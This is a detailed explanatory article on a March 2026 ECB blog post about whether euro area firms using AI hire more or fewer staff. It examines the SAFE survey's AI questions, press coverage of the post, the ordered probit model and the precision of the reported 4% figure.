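# The European Central Bank study of March 2026 on AI and hiring in the euro area

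## What the ECB economists reported in March 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the euro area, the European Union countries that use the euro. Its main task is to keep prices stable, and it follows employment because wages and household spending affect prices. On 4 March 2026, two of its economists, Laura Lebastard and David Sondermann, published *Artificial Intelligence: friend or foe for hiring in Europe today?*, a short analysis of whether firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) hire more or fewer people than other firms. Both work in the part of the bank that covers labour and the supply side of the economy, where Sondermann is a deputy head of division.

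The analysis, by two ECB staff members, appeared on the ECB Blog, which carries posts by staff and Executive Board members. According to a notice under the post, the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the ECB or the Eurosystem, which is the ECB together with the national central banks of the euro area. A blog post has little room to explain methods. This one has three charts and three footnotes, one of which describes the statistical model.

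### The job cuts behind the question

Lebastard and Sondermann start from reports that AI contributed to thousands of job cuts in the United States, at companies such as Amazon and Target. Neither company is a clear example of AI contributing to job cuts.

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025. In a memo to employees, Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of staff, wrote about removing layers and bureaucracy and called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet, as TechRepublic reported in *Amazon Cuts 14,000 Corporate Jobs, Citing AI as ‘Most Transformative Technology’*. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had told staff in a June memo that efficiency gains from AI would leave the company needing fewer people. But two days after the announcement, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven,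 not right now at least". He attributed them to culture, saying fast growth had left Amazon with too many people and too many layers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes both the June memo and the later denial in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*.

The link to AI is even weaker at Target. The retailer cut about 1,800 corporate positions that month, about 800 of which were already vacant. Michael Fiddelke, the incoming chief executive, blamed "too many layers and overlapping work" in a note to staff. Leff (2025), in *Target is eliminating 1,800 corporate jobs*, reported that comparable sales had been flat or falling in nine of the previous eleven quarters and did not mention AI.

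A company's stated reason for a layoff is poor evidence of whether AI caused it, since executives may find AI a flattering explanation for one audience and an awkward one for another. Goldman Sachs gathered somewhat broader evidence by asking its investment bankers about their clients. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that only 11% of the corporate clients were laying people off because of AI, but about a third of technology, media and telecoms companies were. This evidence is also second-hand, because the bankers were describing their clients' decisions.

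When Lebastard and Sondermann's post appeared, economists were debating whether AI could put office workers out of their jobs, Koranyi wrote for Reuters in *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now* (2026). The German insurer Allianz had cited AI as a reason for job cuts, and stock markets had fallen the week before, after a widely shared blog post described a scenario of mass layoffs and weak growth, according to AFP's *AI not hitting European jobs for now*. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, had told the European Parliament in late February that the bank saw no large-scale layoffs linked directly to AI, domain-b reported in *ECB’s Lagarde says AI is boosting productivity* (2026). Lebastard and Sondermann had firm-level data to examine the question.

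### The findings

The data come from the Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises (SAFE), a quarterly survey of non-financial firms that the ECB runs with the European Commission. About 5,000 firms took part (the post first gave the number as 3,500, and the ECB corrected it the same day). Lebastard and Sondermann compared firms of similar size, age, sector, country and business conditions, and reported the following:

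1. Firms that use AI and firms that do not showed no significant difference in creating or cutting jobs.
2. Firms that make significant use of AI were about 4% more likely to take on staff.
3. Firms that invest in AI were nearly 2% more likely to take on staff than firms that do not.
4. Firms that use AI in order to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more.
5. Firms planning to invest in AI were more likely than others to expect a larger workforce a year ahead, so the authors saw no sign of a coming pause in hiring.
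6. The longer-term effect is unclear, because AI has not yet changed production much and the authors expect that it will.

The first and second findings are compatible because "AI use" includes every firm whose employees use the technology at all. Most of those firms use it lightly, so a difference among heavy users can disappear in the average. The fourth finding shows that the survey does pick up firms where AI and a shrinking workforce go together.

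### Why AI can raise or lower a firm's headcount

Economists expect AI to push employment in several directions at once. A hypothetical firm helps to distinguish these effects. The firm has ten employees and designs, builds and fits kitchens. Two of the employees spend their days on quotes, invoices and customers' emails, and the firm buys an AI tool that halves the time this work takes.

If the firm sells as many kitchens as before, it now needs the work of nine people instead of ten. This is called replacement, because AI does work the firm would otherwise employ someone to do. It can happen without a dismissal, since the owner may leave a post empty when a clerk retires or put off a hire that growing sales would otherwise have required.

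The same tool may make other people in the firm more valuable, an effect called complementarity. If it also turns the designer's rough sketch into three finished drawings within the hour, the designer can see more customers in a week and each hour of design work brings in more money, so the owner may want a second designer. This leads to a hire only if there are enough customers, since a faster designer also needs fewer hours for each kitchen.

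The tool also creates new work, such as checking its quotes for mistakes and looking after the online kitchen planner that the firm can now offer. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and contrast it with the displacement effect, their term for replacement. In their framework, new tasks at which people have the advantage always raise the demand for labour, but whether they raise it enough to offset displacement depends on the period. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

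Lower costs can also make the whole firm grow, which economists call the scale effect. Say the kitchen firm has a turnover of €1.5 million a year and each employee costs €50,000. The saved post, less €5,000 for the tool, is worth €45,000, or 3% of turnover. If the owner passes all of this on to customers, kitchens become 3% cheaper. The gain in sales then depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε: the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% cut in price. If staffing grows in line with sales, the new headcount is

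9 × (1 + 0.03 × ε)

The firm shrinks to about 9.3 posts with an elasticity of 1 and grows to about 10.4 with an elasticity of 5. The break-even elasticity is near 3.7. If the owner keeps the saving as profit instead of reinvesting it, the firm stays at nine posts.

The break-even elasticity varies between firms. In the example, wages make up a third of turnover. Where they make up two-thirds, the same saving is worth 6% of turnover, and the break-even elasticity falls to about 1.9. With an elasticity of 3, the same tool would shrink the first firm and enlarge the second. Theory explains what the effects are and how they combine, but the elasticity, the hours saved, the number of new tasks and the owner's choice about prices have to come from data. Without that data, the total effect could be positive or negative.

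*Displacement Is Endogenous*, a simulation from October 2026, illustrates how much the elasticity alone can matter. It models a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points with 4, and by 0.3 points with 8, the last too small to distinguish from zero. AI ended up doing about a third of the work whether or not firms could grow, so in this model the amount of work AI does is a poor guide to how many people lose work. At the low elasticity, more of the loss came from hires that firms did not make (13.0 workers) than from layoffs (8.6). The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast for the euro area.

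Lebastard and Sondermann guess at two reasons why some firms using AI are hiring. One is the scale effect, in which AI helps firms expand more quickly. The other is that firms are bringing in AI while keeping their existing production processes going. In the kitchen firm, this would mean hiring someone to set up the tool while both clerks carry on writing quotes by hand. Headcount would rise to eleven, then might later settle at ten or nine. The firm would count in the survey as one that uses AI and hires, even if AI later replaced some of its workers.

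### From the post to the headlines

Lebastard and Sondermann sum up their evidence in statements of different strength. For the main comparison, they report no significant difference between AI users and non-users. In their conclusions, they write that investment in AI and its intensive use "are not yet replacing jobs" and, a little later, that the effects of AI on employment are "currently still positive". Journalists found support for rather different headlines in these statements.

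AFP reported that AI was not hitting European jobs for now. This is a fair account of the main comparison, but "no significant difference" means only that the difference found in the survey could not be distinguished statistically from zero, not that there was none. AFP also wrote that the economists had warned that the limited effects might continue. This contradicts its source, in which the economists expect AI to transform production and call the longer-term effect unclear.

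The Reuters headline, that AI "may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now", is based on the results for intensive use and investment. Koranyi hedged it by writing of "some jobs", attributing the argument to a blog post and adding that it was not necessarily the ECB's view. "Creating" implies that AI is the cause, which a comparison between firms does not establish. The economists also use causal language, with "impact" in their chart titles and "effects" in the text. Koranyi also quoted their remark that AI-intensive firms "tend, on average, to hire rather than fire". This sounds like a count of hirings against firings, but the 4% figure comes from comparing intensive users with other firms.

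Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) has the headline closest to the post's wording, and its first sentence improves on that wording by saying there is "no clear evidence yet" that the technology is replacing workers. The post best supports this reading. A flat statement that AI is not replacing jobs is hard to reconcile with the finding on firms that use it to cut labour costs, and the economists acknowledge that some firms may be using AI to replace workers.

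Other outlets went further than the post. Modern Diplomacy's *ECB Blog* (2026) said in its headline that an AI hiring boost "may outweigh job losses". Lebastard and Sondermann do write that the firms cutting labour costs are too few to offset the positive effects elsewhere, but their model estimates how likely a firm is to add staff and does not count the jobs gained and lost. The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* (2026) called the post a report by the ECB and said that heavy users of AI were more likely to hire "in the long term". The post contains no such finding, and its authors are least sure about the long term.

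Reporters also disagreed about whom the intensive users were compared with, since the sentence in the post that gives the 4% figure doesn't specify a comparison group. AFP wrote that they were 4% more likely to hire "than average", and so did eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now*, a later version of the same story with the corrected number of firms. The Brussels Times compared them with occasional users.

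Many of these reports used the phrase "so far", as Cyprus Mail had in November 2023 in *AI threatens wages, not jobs so far, ECB paper finds* (2023). That article covered an ECB research bulletin on 16 European countries, which found that sectors exposed to AI had increased their share of employment and that highly skilled jobs had gained most.

Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, cited the post in a speech on 23 March, *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026). He gave the neutral result for AI use first, then the positive result for intensive use, and called the ECB's evidence on employment inconclusive. He also contrasted the post with the bank's regular conversations with very large companies, in which managers expected business to improve but named the streamlining of work with AI as one of the main reasons for a weak employment outlook.

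## The survey and what it counts as using AI

The ECB launched SAFE in 2009 to learn how firms finance themselves. Small and medium-sized firms depend on banks more than large companies do, so a change in interest rates may affect them differently, according to the ECB's *Data and methodological information*. The regular questions cover loans, turnover, profits, investment and the number of employees. The ECB added questions on AI to two rounds, in June and December 2025. Lebastard and Sondermann could therefore compare a firm's answers about AI with its answers about the rest of its business, but they had only a few short questions about AI.

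### Which firms take part

Most rounds of the survey cover 12 countries: Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain. One round a year covers the whole euro area. The small countries missing from the other rounds have less than 3% of the euro area's employees, according to the ECB's *Survey on the access to finance of enterprises* (2025), a guide to the survey's methods. A research company picks firms from a business register by country, size and sector, and interviews most of them by telephone (86% in the December 2024 round, with the rest answering online). The respondent is a general manager, financial director or chief accountant, who knows how many people the firm employs and what it invests but may know less about which programs the staff use.

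The December 2025 round ran from 19 November to 15 December and reached 5,067 firms. The ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* (2026) records that 4,684 of these, or 92%, had fewer than 250 employees, which leaves 383 large firms. Large firms make up 0.2% of euro area firms but have about 30% of the jobs, so the ECB weights its published results by number of employees. On those proportions, a large firm's answer counts about five times as much as a smaller firm's. A published "percentage of firms" is therefore closer to the percentage of jobs in firms that gave that answer.

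SAFE leaves out farming, public administration, education, health care, non-profit bodies, and all of banking and insurance. For a study of AI, the missing banks and insurers may matter most. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, an ECB paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the AI questions. It uses an OECD classification that puts financial services among the sectors with high AI intensity. Banks and insurers also employ many people to process claims, check documents and answer customers, work that AI can partly do. Allianz, the insurer that had cited AI as a reason for job cuts, could not have been in the sample. SAFE cannot show whether finance is cutting jobs faster than other sectors or going through a wave of hiring, so the direction of the error is unknown.

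### How many firms the study used

The corrected figure of 5,000 firms in Lebastard and Sondermann's post is consistent with the 5,067 firms in the December round. The ECB did not explain where the earlier figure of 3,500 came from.

In the notes to their charts, however, the two economists describe a dataset of "around 5,300" firms, more than took part in December. This is odd because a regression (a statistical comparison that holds other factors fixed) normally drops firms that skipped a question, so it uses fewer firms than the survey reached. The charts combine June answers about investment with December answers about use, so the larger number may come from the June round, though this cannot be confirmed from the post. A difference of a couple of hundred firms would probably not change the results much.

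### Use, intensive use and investment

In June 2025 interviewers asked firms whether they had ever invested in AI technologies or were doing so now. They read out a definition that described firms using AI to "streamline internal processes and production", with examples ranging from forecasts of customer demand to chatbots and tools for creating content. They then asked what share of total investment had gone to AI over the previous 12 months.

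About a quarter of firms invest in AI, according to Lebastard and Sondermann. They do not say which of the two answers they used to count a firm as an investor. The choice could matter because a firm that bought a forecasting system in 2021 and has spent nothing on AI since would answer yes to the first question and 0% to the second.

The December question was "How would you assess the use of AI technologies in your firm?" It covered predictive tools (such as machine learning and image recognition), generative tools (such as chatbots) and robotic process automation, which is software that carries out routine office steps like copying data from one program to another. The definition is broad, since much robotic process automation follows fixed rules and does not learn. Firms could choose between four levels of use.

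| Answer offered | Weighted share of firms | How this report classes the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Not currently in use | 27% | Non-user |
| Very infrequent use, or use in pilot projects or experiments | 33% | AI user |
| Moderate use | 31% | AI user |
| Significant use | 7% | AI user and intensive user |

The shares add up to 98%, and the rest are probably firms that answered "don't know". About 70% of firms therefore use AI, nearly half of them at the lowest level. The post's lower figure of two-thirds is probably unweighted, since 3,268 of the 5,067 firms, or 64%, reported some use. Ferrando and colleagues count 2,914 firms that used AI less than significantly. That leaves 354 intensive users, which is a small group to base an estimate on.

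Intensive users usually invest in AI as well. Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026), in *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, found that more than 84% of them had done so, against 33% of moderate users. But if a quarter of firms invest and only 7% use AI intensively, at least seven in ten investors must be lighter users or non-users. This estimate is rough because the two questions were asked six months apart. The post's results for intensive use and for investment therefore describe mostly different firms, so the investment result only weakly supports the result for intensive use.

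The December question doesn't define "significant" by a number of hours, employees or tasks, so each executive has to decide what it means. Two firms that use AI in the same way could easily choose different levels. Executives may compare their firms with competitors, but they know little about them. Ferrando and colleagues report that firms in the same survey underestimated the share of comparable firms that had invested in AI by about 18 percentage points on average.

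### Three hard cases

A bakery with six employees would count as an AI user if its owner sometimes asked a free chatbot to word a notice for the shop window. Chatbots are on the December list, so the right answer would be "very infrequent use". The bakery would not count as an investor, because it would have spent nothing. If the owner began planning orders and shifts with the chatbot every morning, the bakery could fairly answer "significant use", which would put it in the same category as a software company that has rebuilt its products around AI. If the owner paid €20 a month for a better version, it would be harder to say whether the bakery had invested in AI. An accountant would book the subscription as a running cost, but the June definition mentions chatbots without saying whether a subscription to one is an investment.

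A plumbing company whose accounting software uses image recognition to read suppliers' invoices is using AI by the survey's definition, but its answer depends on who takes the call. The chief accountant might know how the program works and answer "moderate use", while the general manager might think of it as bookkeeping and answer that the firm does not use AI. As software makers add AI to ordinary products, more firms will be in this position without having chosen to use AI.

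The survey is least able to detect AI use that employees hide from management, because SAFE interviews one executive per firm and no other employees. If the staff of a translation agency draft their texts with a chatbot on private accounts and tell nobody, the manager will report in good faith that the agency does not use AI.

The plumbing company and the translation agency can both be counted as non-users, while the bakery with its window notices counts as a user although AI has changed almost nothing there. Such cases make the two groups more alike than their labels suggest. This pushes the measured difference in hiring towards zero, unless the misclassified firms also happen to hire differently. That is one reason not to give much weight to the post's finding that AI users and non-users hire alike. The problem should affect the measure of intensive use less, because an executive is unlikely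 to overlook such use, but that measure depends more on what the executive considers "significant".

### Why Eurostat finds far fewer AI users

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has a much lower figure. Its *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. The rate was 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Adoption was rising fast, but another year of growth at that pace would close only 6.5 points of the roughly 50-point gap between Eurostat's figure and the survey's.

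Firm size makes the gap more puzzling. Eurostat's figure covers businesses with at least ten employees, as The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* noted, while SAFE includes smaller ones, which use AI least. In SAFE, 41% of firms with fewer than ten employees do not use AI, compared with 35% of those with 10 to 49, 25% of those with 50 to 249 and 13% of large firms. Without the smallest firms, SAFE's rate of AI use would rise to about 77%.

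Weighting works in the other direction. Eurostat reports a share of enterprises, in which a firm with 12 employees counts as much as one with 12,000. Among euro area firms, 7% have 10 to 49 employees, 1% have 50 to 249 and 0.2% have more. If each of these firms counts once, SAFE's rate of AI use becomes

(7 × 65% + 1 × 75% + 0.2 × 87%) / 8.2 ≈ 67%

So weighting accounts for about 10 points, and 47 remain. The gap is similar among large firms alone, where the mix of sizes hardly matters. In SAFE, 87% of them use AI. Eurostat's figure for 2024 was 41.2%, according to Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*.

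Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Eurostat asks whether enterprises use AI "to conduct their business". CDE Almería's *8% of EU enterprises used AI technologies in 2023* gives Eurostat's definition of AI as systems that use technologies such as text mining, speech recognition or machine learning to predict, recommend or decide on the best action for a specific goal. A manager with two employees who sometimes try out a chatbot could reasonably answer no. In SAFE, the same manager could choose the answer for very infrequent or experimental use. SAFE's rate would fall to 38% if only moderate and significant use counted, and to 7% if only significant use did. Eurostat's rate of 20% lies between these two figures.

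Wording may not fully explain the gap, because the gap varies so much between countries. Eurostat's rates for 2025 were 37.8% in Finland and 16.4% in Italy, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). SAFE's were 82% and 52%, so both surveys put Finland ahead. But Cyprus Mail reported that Greece was below Cyprus (9.27%), near the bottom of Eurostat's table, while in SAFE Greek firms are close to the euro area average of about 70%. A stricter question alone would not move one country so far. Greek executives may understand the levels differently from Finnish ones. The Greek sample is also small, at about 400 firms in a short round if the ECB kept to its usual targets.

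Estimates from other surveys vary widely. Ferrando and colleagues cite research that found AI use at about 70% of firms across the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, so the SAFE figure is not an outlier. A Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, published in October 2026, found that 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger EU firms used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers to organise work or decide on staffing. Most of the users described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The Eurobarometer rate was far lower than SAFE's, even though the survey was almost a year newer and included systems without AI.

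For the question of hiring, Eurostat's narrower wording might sort firms better than SAFE's, because fewer light users would count as users.

### Who the intensive users are

Intensive users are concentrated in a few sectors. Ferrando and colleagues find that 10% of services firms report significant use, compared with 4–5% of firms in industry, trade and construction. Within services, the share reaches 28% in information technology, communications, and research and development, where only 9% of firms do not use AI at all. Some of these companies sell AI tools. A software company that hired more programmers as it grew would count as an intensive user taking on staff, even if its customers were using its products to operate with fewer staff.

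The differences between countries are just as large. In the Netherlands 23% of firms report significant use, and in Belgium 18%, against the average of 7%. In France and Slovakia, only 22% report moderate or significant use. Real differences in technology may explain part of this, but so may language, because the survey company translates the questionnaire and the Dutch word for "significant" may sound less demanding than the French or Slovak one. A similar problem arose in SAFE in 2010, when the ECB reworded a question about sources of finance and more firms in Germany and Austria, but not elsewhere, reported using equity. The ECB changed the German term in the following round.

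The two countries also make up a large share of the small group of intensive users. The ECB's usual targets imply about 400 Belgian and 500 Dutch firms in a short round. At the published rates, these firms would account for close to half of the 354 intensive users interviewed. Lebastard and Sondermann allow for differences between countries in their model, which keeps the Dutch and Belgian economies from driving the result directly but does not make the intensive users typical of the euro area.

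Large firms are much more likely to use AI, but the share of firms that use it intensively is 7–8% in every size class. Chaloupka and colleagues point out that, among firms that use AI, intensive use is therefore more common in the small ones. One explanation is that small firms can change faster. Another is that a few heavy users make up a larger share of a small firm's staff. If two people in a firm of five use AI all day, the manager will call that significant, whereas the manager of a company of 5,000 may regard 200 such users as a pilot project. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no question on how many employees use AI.

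Among firms no more than five years old, 15% report significant use of AI, about twice the share among older firms. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that firms founded around or after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could build AI into their work from the start. But young firms make up only 3% of the sample, about 150 firms, so the 15% is based on roughly two dozen intensive users. Firms at least ten years old make up 92% of the sample and, despite their lower rate of significant use, about nine in ten intensive users.

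Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) found in *Adopting and investing in AI* that listed companies and those with venture capital are more likely than privately owned firms to be moderate users, but about as likely to be intensive users. Intensive use is more clearly linked to what executives believe about their competitors. Chaloupka and colleagues compared intensive users with lighter users of similar size and age in the same industry and country. When an executive's estimate of the share of similar firms investing in AI was 10 percentage points higher, the firm was about 1.9 points more likely to be an intensive user. They attribute this to pressure from competitors, and the link is strongest in information technology and professional services. The causation could also run the other way, since people who work with AI all day may be quicker to assume that other firms use it too.

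## What "4% more likely to hire" measures

Lebastard and Sondermann's 4% figure refers to the chance that a firm's headcount rose during a single quarter, not to how many people the firm recruited or how fast it grew.

### What counts as hiring

In the December round, interviewers asked whether several company indicators, including the number of employees, had "decreased, remained unchanged or increased during the current quarter" (European Commission and ECB questionnaire, *Survey on the access to finance of enterprises, 2025 Q4*). If an executive replied with a number, the interviewer had to ask for the direction of the change instead, so the data on this question include only the direction, not the size, of the change.

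"Hiring" in the post therefore means that a firm had more employees at the interview than at the start of October. A firm that dismisses ten clerks and recruits eleven engineers counts as hiring. A company of 5,000 that adds one employee gives the same answer as a start-up that grows from five to ten. A firm that recruits three people to replace three who left reports no change, although it has hired in the everyday sense.

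"Firing" is just as loose. Lebastard and Sondermann write of layoffs, but the headcount question doesn't separate dismissals from resignations and retirements.

The questionnaire also limits who counts as an employee. Full-time and part-time staff each count as one if they work at least 12 hours a week, so a firm that replaces one full-time worker with two half-time workers would report a rise. Freelancers and unpaid family workers don't count, so a translation agency that stops giving work to ten freelancers would report no change. If AI replaces freelancers before it replaces employees, the responses won't reflect those early losses.

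Each answer covers only the seven to eleven weeks from the start of October to the interview. A shop that took on Christmas staff would count as hiring. A firm that brought in AI in 2024 and hired two programmers that year would report no change unless it grew again in the autumn of 2025.

### How the model turns answers into probabilities

Lebastard and Sondermann analysed these answers with an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. The model gives each firm a hidden score for how strongly its circumstances push it towards a larger workforce:

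score = b × AI + controls + country + sector + age + noise

"AI" is 1 for a firm in the AI group, such as the intensive users, and 0 for a firm in the comparison group. b is how much higher the score is for the AI group, other things being equal. The noise stands for all the influences the survey doesn't record, and in the model it follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

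Two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, cut the score into three ranges. A firm's headcount falls if its score is below c₁, rises if its score is above c₂, and stays the same in between. If s is the score without the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, then

probability of a rise = 1 − Φ(c₂ − s)

probability of a fall = Φ(c₁ − s)

The computer finds the values of b, the thresholds and the weights on the controls that best fit the firms' answers. The marginal effect of AI is the probability of a rise with AI set to 1, minus the same probability with AI set to 0.

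Lebastard and Sondermann list the controls in a footnote. The table pairs each control with the closest question in the December questionnaire.

| Control | What firms were asked |
|---|---|
| Number of employees | The number of staff working at least 12 hours a week |
| Change in turnover | Whether turnover rose, fell or stayed the same this quarter |
| Change in investment | The same, for property, plant and equipment |
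| Change in profitability | The same, for net income after taxes |
| Change in economic outlook | Whether the firm's own outlook for sales and profits or its business plan improved, worsened or stayed the same |
| Expected investment | Whether investment in property, plant and equipment will rise, fall or stay the same next quarter |
| Country, sector and age | Location, main activity and year of registration |

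Country, sector and age are fixed effects, so each country, sector and age group has its own constant in the score. If Dutch firms hired more than Italian firms that autumn for reasons unrelated to AI, the constants account for the difference.

The footnote describes the investment expectations as "one year ahead", probably by mistake, because firms in that round gave their general investment plans only for the next quarter. The only investment question with a 12-month horizon was about the share going to AI. Separately, AI may change some of the controls, such as turnover, which would make it harder to interpret the 4% as an effect of AI.

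An example with assumed numbers shows how the model works. Say that among firms that don't use AI, headcount falls in 15%, stays the same in 65% and rises in 20%. If their score without noise is 0, the thresholds must be −1.036 and 0.842. Now suppose that intensive use raises the score by 0.135. The probability of a rise becomes

1 − Φ(0.842 − 0.135) ≈ 24%

and the probability of a fall becomes

Φ(−1.036 − 0.135) ≈ 12%

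The remaining 64% of firms stay the same size. Out of 100 firms, four more grow and three fewer shrink, but most firms in both groups do neither.

This is a much smaller difference than a 4% larger workforce. If every firm had ten employees and each change in headcount were one person, the intensive users would end the quarter with about 0.7% more jobs than the non-users.

### Four percentage points or 4 per cent

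The post's phrase "about 4% more likely" can mean either a difference of 4 percentage points or a relative increase of 4%. If 20% of comparable firms add staff, the first meaning gives a share of 24% and the second gives 20.8%, which is less than one extra firm in a hundred.

The chart suggests that the "4%" is a difference of four percentage points. Its label is "percentage marginal probability of an increase in the workforce", and its notes describe the bars as marginal effects, which are differences between two probabilities. *Average discrete change for a categorical explanatory variable*, a guide to calculating such effects, gives an example from a closely related model. A man has a 0.239 probability of describing his health as excellent, and an otherwise similar woman has a 0.220 probability. The guide gives the difference, 0.019, as "about two percentage points". In relative terms,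 the man is almost 9% more likely to give that answer.

Other ECB economists using the same survey have also written percentage points with a percent sign. In their bulletin article, Ferrando and colleagues wrote that intensive users were more likely than non-users to expect higher turnover and investment, "by 21% and 13%". The figures are regression coefficients for a yes-or-no outcome, so they are differences in probability. In their longer paper, they reported the corresponding results as 17 and 9 percentage points. These estimates are lower because they added controls for recent turnover and investment.

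How large 4 percentage points is depends on how many firms were growing anyway:

| Comparable firms with rising headcount (assumed) | After a rise of 4 percentage points | After a relative rise of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% (two-fifths more firms) | 10.4% |
| 20% | 24% (one-fifth more) | 20.8% |
| 30% | 34% (about one-eighth more) | 31.2% |

Lebastard and Sondermann don't give the actual share for late 2025, and neither does the ECB's report on the survey round. According to that report, firms on average expected employment to grow by 1% over the next year, but the median firm expected no growth. So at most half of firms, by weight, expected to be larger a year later, and the share that grew within one quarter was probably well below half.

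A headcount series from the ECB (2026) data portal gives the net balance, which is the percentage of firms whose headcount rose minus the percentage whose headcount fell. The balance alone doesn't show either percentage, because a balance of 5 could come from 20% rising and 15% falling, or from 10% rising and 5% falling. The 20% in the example is therefore a guess, and so is any statement that intensive users were "a fifth more likely" to grow.

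Even with the right baseline, the 4-point increase would not apply to every firm. In the model, the same shift of 0.135 raises a struggling firm's chance of growing from 5% to only 6.6%, but raises a 40% chance to about 45%. The published figure is either an average over firms or the result for a firm with average characteristics, and the post doesn't specify which.

The model also has a single b for all sectors. It therefore assumes that AI makes the same difference to hiring in services as in construction, although the sector constants let overall hiring differ. The Banque de France (2026) analysed expected employment growth in the same survey round. It found that manufacturing and services firms using AI more intensively tended to expect faster growth, but it found no clear relationship in construction and trade. Expected growth is not the outcome behind the 4%, but if actual hiring follows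 the same pattern, 4 points is too high for some sectors and too low for others.

### Why more hiring means less firing in this model

In the worked example, the shift that made a rise more likely also made a fall less likely. This would happen with any numbers, because the ordered probit uses one score for both outcomes. Raising the score moves firms away from the lower threshold and towards the upper one.

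In standard ordered response models, a factor's effect on the probability of each category can change sign only once from the lowest category to the highest. With three categories, a factor that makes rises more likely must therefore make falls less likely. Boes and Winkelmann, in *Ordered Response Models*, call the standard models "overly restrictive" for this reason.

AI might instead lead some firms to expand and others to shrink. Suppose the share of firms that shrink goes from 15% to 19% and the share that expand goes from 20% to 24%, so that 43% of firms change size instead of 35%. An ordered probit can't represent this pattern. The extra growth and the extra shrinkage pull b in opposite directions, so its best fit is close to zero. An economist looking only at the marginal effect would conclude that AI made no difference.

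If rises had become six points more common and falls two points more common, b would be positive. Under the model, that would mean AI users were less likely to shrink, even though they were more likely to.

Lebastard and Sondermann's remark that AI-intensive firms "hire rather than fire" is partly built into their model. The data determine the sign and size of b, but if b is positive, an ordered probit necessarily implies both more hiring and less firing. The post also reports less hiring and more layoffs at firms that use AI to cut labour costs. Those two results also come from a single estimate, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

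Fitting one yes-or-no model to rises and another to falls would show whether the restriction matters here. No such check appears in the post, perhaps for lack of space. An ordered probit is still a good starting point because it uses data from shrinking firms as well as growing ones to estimate b, and the extra information is valuable when the survey has so few intensive users.

### How precise the 4% is

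The post gives no standard error or confidence interval for the 4%, either in its text or in the notes to its chart. Readers can roughly estimate the uncertainty from the published counts, but they first need to know which firms are being compared.

Lebastard and Sondermann describe the heavy users as firms that "frequently use AI" or "make significant use" of it, and as "AI-intensive". These are probably the 354 intensive users. The comparison group is less clear. In the sentence before the 4% figure, they contrast frequent users with firms that rarely use AI, which could mean light users, non-users or both. Ferrando and colleagues compared intensive users with non-users and stated this in the notes to their charts. Lebastard and Sondermann may well have made the same comparison.

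The number of non-users follows from another question. Interviewers asked 4,614 firms why they didn't use AI, or didn't use it more. Of these, 2,914 were light or moderate users, which leaves 1,700 that didn't use it at all. With the shares from the worked example, the standard error of the raw gap between intensive users and non-users is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 354 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,700) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, nearly 5 points either way. A measured gap of 4 points would be compatible with anything from about 1 point less hiring among intensive users to 9 points more.

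This margin of error hardly depends on the comparison group, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 354 intensive users. Comparing them with all 4,614 other firms would only reduce the margin from 4.8 to 4.6 points.

The calculation gives another reason to read the 4% as percentage points. A relative increase of 4% would be a gap of 0.8 points, and the margin of error would be almost six times as large, so a survey of this size could not distinguish the gap from zero.

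The margin in the actual model will be different, for several reasons:

- The ordered probit also uses the answers of shrinking firms. With the assumed shares, this alone narrows the margin to about 4 points.
- Controls such as the change in turnover explain some of the variation in headcount, which should narrow it further.
- The fixed effects compare intensive users mainly with other firms in the few countries and sectors where they are concentrated, so many of the 1,700 non-users add little information, and the margin widens.
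- If the economists weighted firms by employment, as Ferrando and colleagues did, the extra weight of large firms would cut the effective sample by roughly two-fifths and widen the margin by about 30%.

A margin of error of 4 to 6 points seems plausible, so the 4-point estimate is close to the threshold for statistical significance and may fall short of it. Ferrando and colleagues use 90% intervals in their charts, a looser standard that reduces the margin for the raw gap to 4.1 points.

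In the longer paper, the closest result to the 4% is that intensive users expected their headcount to grow by about 1.1 percentage points more over the next 12 months than comparable non-users did. This estimate is also uncertain, and Ferrando and colleagues call it "imprecisely measured". It comes from the same intensive users in the same survey round as the 4%, but the two can't be compared directly because this one is growth in the number of employees.

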